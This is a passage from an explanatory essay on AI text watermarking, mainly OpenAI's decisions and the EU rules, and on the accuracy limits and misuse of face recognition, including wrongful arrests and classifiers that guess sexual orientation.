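The second reason OpenAI gave was that even a low false positive rate would produce many false flags across a large volume of text. At 1%, a platform that checked ten million human-written posts would wrongly flag 100,000. But the operator can choose a stricter threshold. If the green-list detector in the example allowed only one false flag per million human texts, the platform could expect about 10. The detector would then catch only about 5% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens, but still about 99% of those of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Real texts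 vary more than this simple model assumes, so the true detection rates would be lower. The objection is still a good one for short posts, but much weaker for long essays. OpenAI had released a classifier the year before that wrongly flagged 9% of human texts, so its standards had risen.

At the time, OpenAI was also studying signed metadata for text, which would produce no false positives because nobody can forge the signature. But it is hard to keep a signature attached to a paragraph that someone copies from ChatGPT into an essay, and OpenAI said it was too early to tell how well the idea would work.

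Metadata can also put people in danger. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her editing software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, and it attaches the same kind of signed metadata that OpenAI uses for images. The metadata could identify her even though she never used AI. A simple watermark that marks all of a company's text in the same way carries no such details, an advantage OpenAI didn't mention.

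### The reported commercial motive

OpenAI also had money at stake. According to The Decoder, an internal survey found that nearly a third of ChatGPT users would be put off by a text detector. OpenAI could watermark only its own models, so those users could move to a rival's. Yet in a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people favoured detection and transparency by four to one. This survey was probably the 2023 poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentions in its case study.

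The two results are consistent, because someone can want AI text in general to be detectable and still prefer a chatbot that doesn't mark their own. Saying in a survey that you are put off is also very different from leaving, so the company would have lost far fewer than a third of its users.

The worry about losing customers is hard to reconcile with the claim that the watermark was trivial to evade. People who could easily remove it would have little reason to leave. If OpenAI expected to lose many customers, it must have thought that the watermark would catch a lot of ordinary users, or at least that they would fear it. That makes the watermark sound more useful to teachers than OpenAI's public statement did.

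None of this proves that OpenAI made its decision for commercial reasons. Staff also discussed giving the detector directly to teachers, or to companies that help schools find AI-written work, which would have kept it from the general public. The Decoder reports that in June 2024 OpenAI decided to look at less controversial alternatives and wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation. A law requiring every company to use watermarks would remove much of the commercial problem, because users would have fewer unwatermarked products to switch to.

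### Testing the stigma argument

OpenAI's other stated reason was that the watermark could harm some groups more than others. OpenAI gave the example of non-native English speakers, who find AI useful for writing and might face stigma for using it.

This differs from the bias that Liang and colleagues found in ordinary detectors, because a watermark detector rarely flags unaided writing, whatever the writer's level of English. When it flags a non-native speaker's essay, the harm comes from a teacher taking the flag to mean that ChatGPT wrote the essay, rather than that ChatGPT was involved.

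Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, objects that a label that says only that AI was used groups non-native speakers and some disabled people with people who use AI to deceive. Xie and colleagues found that the model changes more of non-native speakers' writing, so these writers are also likely to be flagged more often for the same request.

OpenAI described a real harm, but withholding the watermark was a poor remedy. In 2024, many schools kept using detectors that could wrongly flag writers with plain or formal English, and others relied on hunches. A non-native speaker who wrote an essay alone would have been safer with a watermark detector than with most of these alternatives, but one who had used ChatGPT to correct the grammar might have been worse off. Which group is larger varies by school, and OpenAI published no estimate.

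The company could instead have left the mark off when the model only corrected someone's writing. The EU's rules don't require a mark when AI only assists with standard editing. But a student could then have one company's model write an essay and another's correct it, and the second would not add a mark. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, also thinks it reasonable for Anthropic not to separate fully generated text from text its model only contributed to, given the scale and the method it uses.

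The stigma argument is more convincing as a reason to restrict the detector. OpenAI had seen in 2023 that people ignored its warnings, so it had good reason to doubt that they would read a watermark result carefully. It could have watermarked the text and given the detector to a few approved organisations, which is more or less what it did two years later.

### A public checker for images and audio

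In May 2026 OpenAI opened a checker to everyone, but only for images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the tool looks for two marks that OpenAI now adds to its images, rather than guessing from an image's appearance as the 2024 classifier did. The marks are signed metadata and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. The metadata gives more detail, and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. In July OpenAI extended the checker to audio and let developers build it into their own software.

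The company once thought that watermarks were too easy to remove and metadata too easy to lose. It still considers neither enough alone, but an image that loses one may keep the other. The change of method also made a public release safer. When the checker finds no mark, it gives no verdict on where the image came from, whereas the old text classifier had to rate every text on a scale from very unlikely to likely AI-written.

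The tool's limits are still easy to misunderstand. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* says the tool isn't designed to recognise other companies' images and may miss OpenAI's own if the mark is missing or damaged. Someone who checks a fake photograph from another company's generator will learn nothing from the result, but may take it as a sign that the photograph is real.

OpenAI left text out. The company says text needs separate treatment because people can easily rewrite, translate or edit it (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

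### The EU watermark of October 2026

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would start marking text after all. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company presents the decision as a response to the EU's AI Act and calls text watermarks "early technologies with significant limitations". It had already said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that it was working to extend its marking to text, in line with its commitments under the EU's code of practice.

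The watermark, called textGrain, adds a statistical signal to the model's choice of words, without special characters or any visible change. Where it applies depends on the user:

| Who uses the model | Is the text watermarked? |
|---|---|
| Eligible users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, on every plan | Yes, introduced over several weeks |
| ChatGPT and Codex users elsewhere | Not by default |
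| Businesses that build on OpenAI's models, anywhere | Only if they switch it on, for certain models |

Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which models are open to businesses or what makes a ChatGPT text eligible. Businesses have to switch the watermark on, so it will do little to expose a business that uses OpenAI's models to write fake reviews.

OpenAI also published scores on standard AI tests, which were similar with and without the watermark, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The company said textGrain matched or beat the other methods it had tried, including Google's, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison in OpenAI's documents.

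### How often the detector finds it

OpenAI's published detection figures assume a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that, on texts about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the writer has less choice of words.

In the green-list example, doubling the length from 200 to 400 tokens doubles the average surplus of green tokens, from 22 to 44, but the random variation in human text grows only by a factor of √2. Detection would rise from about 80% to about 98%. OpenAI's figure of 95% is a little lower, probably because some passages allow so few word choices that the signal is weak even at 400 tokens. The 99.9% effectiveness reported in 2024 assumed enough text, so it doesn't conflict with these results.

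In Rijo, detection drops to 17% after someone changes 25% of the words. The green-list method offers an explanation for such a large drop. If each list depends on the previous token, a token still counts as evidence only if both it and the one before it survive. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, about 56% (0.75 × 0.75) still count. In the 200-token example, detection would fall from about 80% to 28%. If each list depended on the three previous tokens, detection would fall to about 9%.

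Suppose a teacher in the EU collects answers of about 150 words from 1,000 students, and machines wrote 200 of them, half with watermarked ChatGPT and half with other companies' models. At OpenAI's rates, the detector finds 80 of the 100 watermarked answers, misses nearly all the other machine-written ones, and flags about 8 honest students by chance. If everyone who used ChatGPT changes a quarter of the words, detection falls to 17%. The detector then finds only 17 watermarked answers but still flags the same 8 honest students, so nearly a third of the flagged students are innocent, up from about 9%.

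### Who can use the text detector

OpenAI did not put the detector on its public website. Researchers and expert organisations can apply for access, and the company decides case by case. OpenAI says it restricts access because the detector can miss watermarks and produce false positives. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, notes that a newsroom might qualify, but that a positive result would not show who wrote the text or how much a person had edited it. The detector also does not identify the user or reveal their prompts.

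The figures support OpenAI's caution about short texts. A 1% rate of false flags is too high for accusing students over 150-word answers, and a public tool would be available to everyone who misused the 2023 classifier. It also makes sense to start with researchers, who can test textGrain on non-native speakers, lightly edited text and subjects other than psychology before anyone's grades depend on it.

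Evasion is a weaker justification, and OpenAI doesn't seem to rely on it. The company plans to open-source the technology, so people could run their own copy with their own key and learn roughly how much rewriting defeats it, without using OpenAI's detector.

The restriction has drawn criticism too. Ball (2026) complains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that the EU's rules produce "Machine-Only Transparency", a disclosure that a detector can read but a person looking at the text cannot. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who developed OpenAI's earlier watermark during two years at the company, was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

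OpenAI's text detector was still closed to the public when Byrne's article came out on 2 December, the day the duty to mark AI content began to cover older systems. By contrast, Mistral, a French AI company, announced a public page that day for checking whether content carries Mistral's marks (*Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*).

OpenAI could address part of this criticism without opening the detector to everyone. It could let accused students have the disputed text checked through an independent body, or refuse to give results for texts shorter than, say, 400 tokens, which would exclude the passages on which the detector does worst.

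### Which reasons gave way to law

In all these decisions, OpenAI worried that people would trust a detector too much. Solaiman and colleagues warned against relying on the GPT-2 detector alone. OpenAI withdrew the 2023 classifier partly because users had ignored a similar warning, and it has since preferred to limit who sees the results. It opened the image checker only once the checker had marks to look for and could abstain when it found none. The law has not forced OpenAI to abandon this caution, because the EU's code allows companies to restrict text detectors to approved experts.

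OpenAI began marking text even though all its reasons for not doing so still held in October 2026. Its own tests show that editing still removes most of the signal, the detector still produces false positives, and it still can't show a teacher how much of an essay the student wrote. These problems are the same in Dublin, where ChatGPT now marks its text, as in London, where by default it doesn't. The law is the obvious difference between the two cities. OpenAI says that starting in one region lets it learn from real use, which is sensible, but it had been considering a text watermark since 2022 and started only when the EU required one.

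The law also weakened the commercial objection to watermarks inside the EU, since users there can't avoid them by switching to another large company that obeys the rules. The objection still applies elsewhere. Anthropic marks its text worldwide, so an American customer who wants unmarked text now has a reason to prefer ChatGPT. That may have nothing to do with OpenAI's decision, but it gives the company little commercial reason to extend the watermark beyond the EU voluntarily. Abu-Fadel reports that OpenAI hasn't said whether it will.

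## Face recognition and the limits of arguing from accuracy

People have already argued over the errors of face recognition, as they are only now starting to do with text detectors. Face recognition became much more accurate after critics complained, so it is a good test of how much of such an argument better accuracy can settle. The technology does three jobs. Face analysis guesses something about a person, such as sex or age. Verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Identification searches a collection of photographs, called a gallery, for the person in a picture, as police do with an image of a suspect.

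### Gender Shades and the repeat test

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, to get a wide range of skin types. The programs made these shares of errors:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
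|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

None of this showed in the overall accuracy figures, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. To check whether poorer photographs from some parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where image quality was consistent, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. MIT News reports that two of the programs were wrong 46.5% and 46.8% of the time for the women with the darkest skin, which is little better than chance.

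The companies responded quickly. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, and *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s to 4.1% and IBM's to 17.0%. Amazon, which was not in the first test, had a rate of 31.4%. Publishing error rates by group evidently pushed the named companies to reduce them. But Microsoft withdrew its gender labels in 2022, four years after it had nearly closed the gap.

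*Gender Shades* measured face analysis, but many people have since cited it as if it measured identification. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats the two as separate lines of research. A program that mistakes a woman for a man may still recognise her, so face recognition used by police needs its own tests.

### Tests of recognition by group

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran those tests in 2019 on 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update. NIST found that the rate of false positives, where an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good photographs, the rate was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The rate of false negatives, where an algorithm fails to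 match two photographs of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than three.

Engineers can reduce both false negatives and false positives. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces many false negatives to bad photography, such as underexposing dark skin or failing to adjust the camera for a very tall person. False positives differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* adds that NIST tests any algorithm a developer submits, including early versions that nobody sells, so the worst results overstate the errors of the algorithms police are likely to buy.

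Accuracy has improved since then. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the scientist who presents NIST's tests, describes two algorithms from 2014 that failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. But for most of the algorithms that developers submit, the false match rate still depends on the demographic group. With one fixed threshold, an algorithm in the talk mistook one young man from Eastern Europe for another about once in 24,000 comparisons, and one young man from West Africa for another about once in 1,550. In another example, a gallery search produced a false match for 1 in 16 East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 East European men.

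But the top-ranked algorithms on the market now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. A police force could therefore avoid much of the gap by buying one of these instead of keeping an old algorithm.

### What the gallery adds

Each face in the gallery adds another chance of a false match, just as each essay did for an honest student. If two different people match with probability *m* and the gallery holds *N* people, a search for someone who isn't in it returns a false match with probability of about *N* × *m*, as long as that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a match, so a casino with 10,000 visitors a day will wrongly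 flag about five of them.

The make-up of the gallery matters as much as the error rate. In another of Grother's examples, a gallery holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 people from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. The example assumes, for simplicity, that people match only members of their own group. A thousand searches from each group then produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger.

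Suppose the developer then reduces the false match rate to 1 in 10 million for everyone. The same searches now produce 2 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger, because the larger group has four times as many faces to match. This would be a great improvement, but the two groups would still not face equal risk. If police arrest one group more often, that group will make up more of the gallery. The ACLU of Maryland raised this concern about Baltimore, where police used to arrest tens of thousands of people a year who were never prosecuted, most of them people of colour, and asked whether their booking photographs were still in the database.

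Police often set the program to return a fixed number of candidates, however weak the scores. Grother points out that the false alarm rate is then 100% whenever the culprit isn't in the gallery, because the program always returns somebody, as stylometry.net did with its 20 names. A better algorithm doesn't lower that rate, and may even return a more convincing lookalike.

### Why companies refused or paused

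Companies have given several reasons for limiting face recognition, and better accuracy would answer only some of them:

| Decision | Main reason given | Would low, equal error rates answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google declines to sell a general service (2018) | Risk of abuse, open technical and policy questions | Only the technical part |
| Microsoft refuses a Californian police agency (reported 2019) | Officers would wrongly hold more women and minorities | Yes |
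| Microsoft refuses cameras in an unfree country's capital (reported 2019) | Threat to freedom of assembly | No |
| IBM stops selling general face recognition (2020) | Mass surveillance and racial profiling | Only where profiling comes from errors |
| Amazon pauses police use for a year (2020) | Congress needs time to write rules | No |
| Microsoft refuses US police departments (2020) | No national law grounded in human rights | No |
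| Microsoft withdraws emotion and gender labels (2022) | No agreed definition of emotion, risk of stereotyping and discrimination | No |

Microsoft's refusal in the Californian case rests most clearly on accuracy. Brad Smith, the company's president, said that the agency wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects (Claims Journal (2019)). Microsoft had trained its software mostly on white and male faces and expected it to make more mistakes on everyone else. That was a good reason to refuse in 2019, but it would be a poor one today if the agency offered to use a top-ranked algorithm, even though officers would still be running a face search on every driver they stopped. A company that objects to the searches themselves should say so, because otherwise it implies that it will agree once the software is accurate enough.

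Smith's other refusal didn't depend on the software being inaccurate. According to Weiss (2019), Microsoft feared that the cameras would suppress freedom of assembly, and they would do so more effectively if they recognised more protesters. Microsoft did sell its software to an American prison, which it considered a more contained setting.

Google announced its refusal in a December 2018 post that also praised face recognition for helping to find missing people. It said it would not offer a general-purpose service "before working through important technology and policy questions". The following year, after commissioning a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR, it began selling the celebrity recognition service that Shevlane cites. 9to5Google's *Google Cloud unveils facial ‘Celebrity Recognition’ API that follows AI Principles* notes that the service is not "general purpose", so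 the refusal still stood. Whatever the service's error rate, customers can't use it to find private critics because the gallery doesn't include them.

The decisions of June 2020 came within days of one another, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) reports that IBM stopped selling face recognition for the foreseeable future, Amazon announced its pause, and Microsoft followed a day later. Two years later, Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for its face recognition service and explain how they would use it.

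Some of these policies have lasted better than others. Microsoft's ban on sales to US police departments remains in place because Congress has still not passed the law that Microsoft set as its condition for ending it. In 2021 Amazon extended its pause until further notice, but a 2024 Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project using Amazon's software. IBM agreed in 2023 to build a biometric system for the British Home Office that includes face matching, and said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system wasn't for mass surveillance. Google set no date for ending its refusal, and in a 2026 copy of *Our approach to facial recognition* it still says it shares many of the concerns about misuse. In 2025, however, the company dropped a broader pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms.

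The refusals probably did little to reduce what police could do, because specialist suppliers kept selling to them. Florida's shared police system, which 263 local departments were using in 2022, runs on algorithms from the French company Idemia. The refusals may have done more to warn lawmakers than to limit supply.

### Equal accuracy for a persecuted group

Some critics think fixing the errors is the wrong goal. Nabil Hassein argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) that Black people have no reason to want software that helps the police recognise them. The argument is that a state uses the tool mainly to control a group, whose members sometimes escape because the tool works badly on them, so better accuracy removes that escape.

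In 2019 the New York Times reported that police in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used software 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. An engineer who made that software more accurate on Uyghur faces would have helped the police find more Uyghurs. Under the earlier formula for harm, a better classifier can do more damage when the correct flags are the harmful ones.

The same worry applies, less severely, in democracies. According to a Wired report cited by Biometric Update, police have used the Florida system to try to identify peaceful protesters, and nobody audits it for misuse. In a US complaint listed by the AI Incident Database in January 2026, two people alleged that immigration agents had used surveillance software to identify them while they recorded an operation, and had threatened to add them to a database of domestic terrorists. The Department of Homeland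 Security denies that such a database exists.

Suppose a government photographs 1,000 protesters from a minority and its software correctly names 600 of them. It also wrongly names 50 members of the minority who stayed home. An improved version correctly names 950 protesters and wrongly names only 5 people who stayed home. The improvement spares 45 people but exposes 350 more protesters. The minority is worse off unless a wrong match does about eight times as much harm as a correct one, which is unlikely.

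One weakness of the argument is that it assumes poor accuracy mostly means missed faces, when the largest gaps NIST found were in false positives. Software with that flaw still finds many of the people the police want, so it doesn't hide the group, and it also wrongly matches other members. These extra false matches can slow the police down, but they put innocent members of the group under suspicion.

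### Innocent people in jail

Those false accusations are well documented in the United States. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 people whom police wrongfully arrested after relying on a false match. One of them, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in jail after Maryland detectives obtained warrants for her arrest, although she lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. Someone on an email list for investigators had run a picture of a bank fraud suspect through face recognition and sent back her name. The detectives compared the photographs by eye, thought they looked alike, and did not tell the court about the software when they applied for the warrants.

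Most of the people on the list are Black. Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT* put the count at six of seven in August 2024, though several of the later cases, including Williams's, involve white people. Mistakes by shops can also affect some groups more than others. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

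Anyone who opposes improving the software has to accept more cases like these while police keep using it. That is a strong reply to Hassein wherever a ban is unlikely. But better software might not have prevented the arrests. Detectives could have checked whether Williams was in Oklahoma, as her social media posts indicated. In Detroit, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

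In several arrests, police put the person the software picked into a photo line-up with people who looked less like the culprit, and the witness naturally picked the closest match. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests of this kind. In the case of Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the crime, the software gave a similarity score of 93%. Like a text detector's percentage, this score isn't the probability of being right, but a busy officer could easily think it is.

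An officer's own comparison adds little, because people are bad at matching strangers' faces. Grother notes that algorithms are far better at it, especially when the person checking is tired, untrained or hurried. But a human investigator can add other evidence, such as an alibi, a fingerprint or a phone record.

Courts and some police forces have started to require evidence beyond a face recognition match before an arrest. Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, another man on the list, and its officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar rule into law. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had him jailed for cheque fraud. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID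 Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a written policy of treating matches only as leads, but it did not prevent the arrest.

Nobody knows how common such arrests are. Osorio isn't on the ACLU's list, and the Federation of American Scientists counted only nine cases in March 2026. Police don't publish how many searches they run, and defendants may never learn that software identified them. The known cases prove that the harm is real and severe, but they aren't enough to calculate an error rate.

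### Guessing sexual orientation from photographs

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, at Stanford University, published a classifier whose purpose was disputed. *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* used 35,326 photographs of white people from a US dating website. The researchers inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partners that person was looking for. An existing face recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learned to predict orientation from those numbers.

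Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model picked the gay man 81% of the time. For pairs of women, its accuracy was 71%. With five photographs of each person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges who saw one photograph of each person were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

News reports often described this as 91% accuracy, but exactly one of the two men in the test was always gay. Wang and Kosinski also ran a more realistic test, with 1,000 men of whom 70 were gay. Of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay, 47 were, so its precision was 47% and it missed 23 gay men. If only 3% of the men had been gay and the error rates had stayed the same, precision would have been about 27%. The model did much better at the top of its list, where nine of the ten highest-rated men were gay, so a government could have used it to find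 a few victims if it didn't care how many it missed.

Wang and Kosinski said they published as a warning. They argued that they had built nothing new, since companies and governments already had the same tools and photographs, and that gay people and lawmakers needed to know about the danger. Two American advocacy groups, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the research dangerous and flawed. They objected that it left out people of colour, bisexual people and transgender people, and that it could harm gay people in countries hostile to them and straight people whom the software wrongly labelled gay.

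Other critics questioned what the model had learned. Wang and Kosinski suggested that their results fitted a theory that prenatal hormones affect both sexual orientation and face shape. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018) that the model could have relied on make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that a handful of yes-or-no questions about such habits predicted women's orientation nearly as well as the model had from one photograph. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) confirmed that orientation could be predicted from a new set of dating photographs. Accuracy was still 63% for men and 72% for women when the faces were heavily blurred, so bone structure is unlikely to explain all of the predictive power.

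This criticism seriously weakens the biological claim but only partly weakens the warning. A model that depends on grooming would probably fail on passport photographs, but it could still expose someone through a dating profile. It would also label straight men as gay if they happened to dress or pose like the gay men in the sample. An official in a country where gay sex is a crime may not care whether the model relies on biology or grooming.

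The strongest argument for publishing is that anyone with the photographs could have copied the method in an afternoon. But a paper in a respected psychology journal also gives the idea credibility. An official who would have dismissed face-reading as superstition might try it after reading that it worked in a Stanford study. Wang and Kosinski could have tested a less dangerous trait to warn the public that photographs reveal private information, so it isn't clear that they needed to test this one.

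### What EU law bans whatever the accuracy

The European Union has since prohibited selling or using such a classifier. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans several uses of biometric data outright:

- sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
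- building face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- identifying people in public places by live face recognition for law enforcement, with exceptions.

None of these bans has an accuracy threshold. A company whose software inferred sexual orientation would break the law however accurate the software was, and could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Lawmakers cited the poor reliability of emotion recognition among their reasons for restricting it, but using a more accurate emotion detector in an office would still be illegal.

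The exceptions for live identification also depend on purpose. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The law treats a search for a kidnapped child differently from a search for a protester, even if both use the same software with the same error rates.

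Rules about use also have gaps. The Act exempts national security, and it exempts systems developed only for scientific research, so it would not have stopped Wang and Kosinski's study. The ban on live identification doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act regulates more lightly. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride marches. Civil rights groups argued that this broke the Act. Whether it did depends partly on how soon after filming the police run the search, although the delay makes no difference to the person they identify.

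The ban on inferring sexual orientation applies only to biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A program that inferred it from the content of someone's anonymous posts would probably fall outside the ban, although it could do the writer the same harm.
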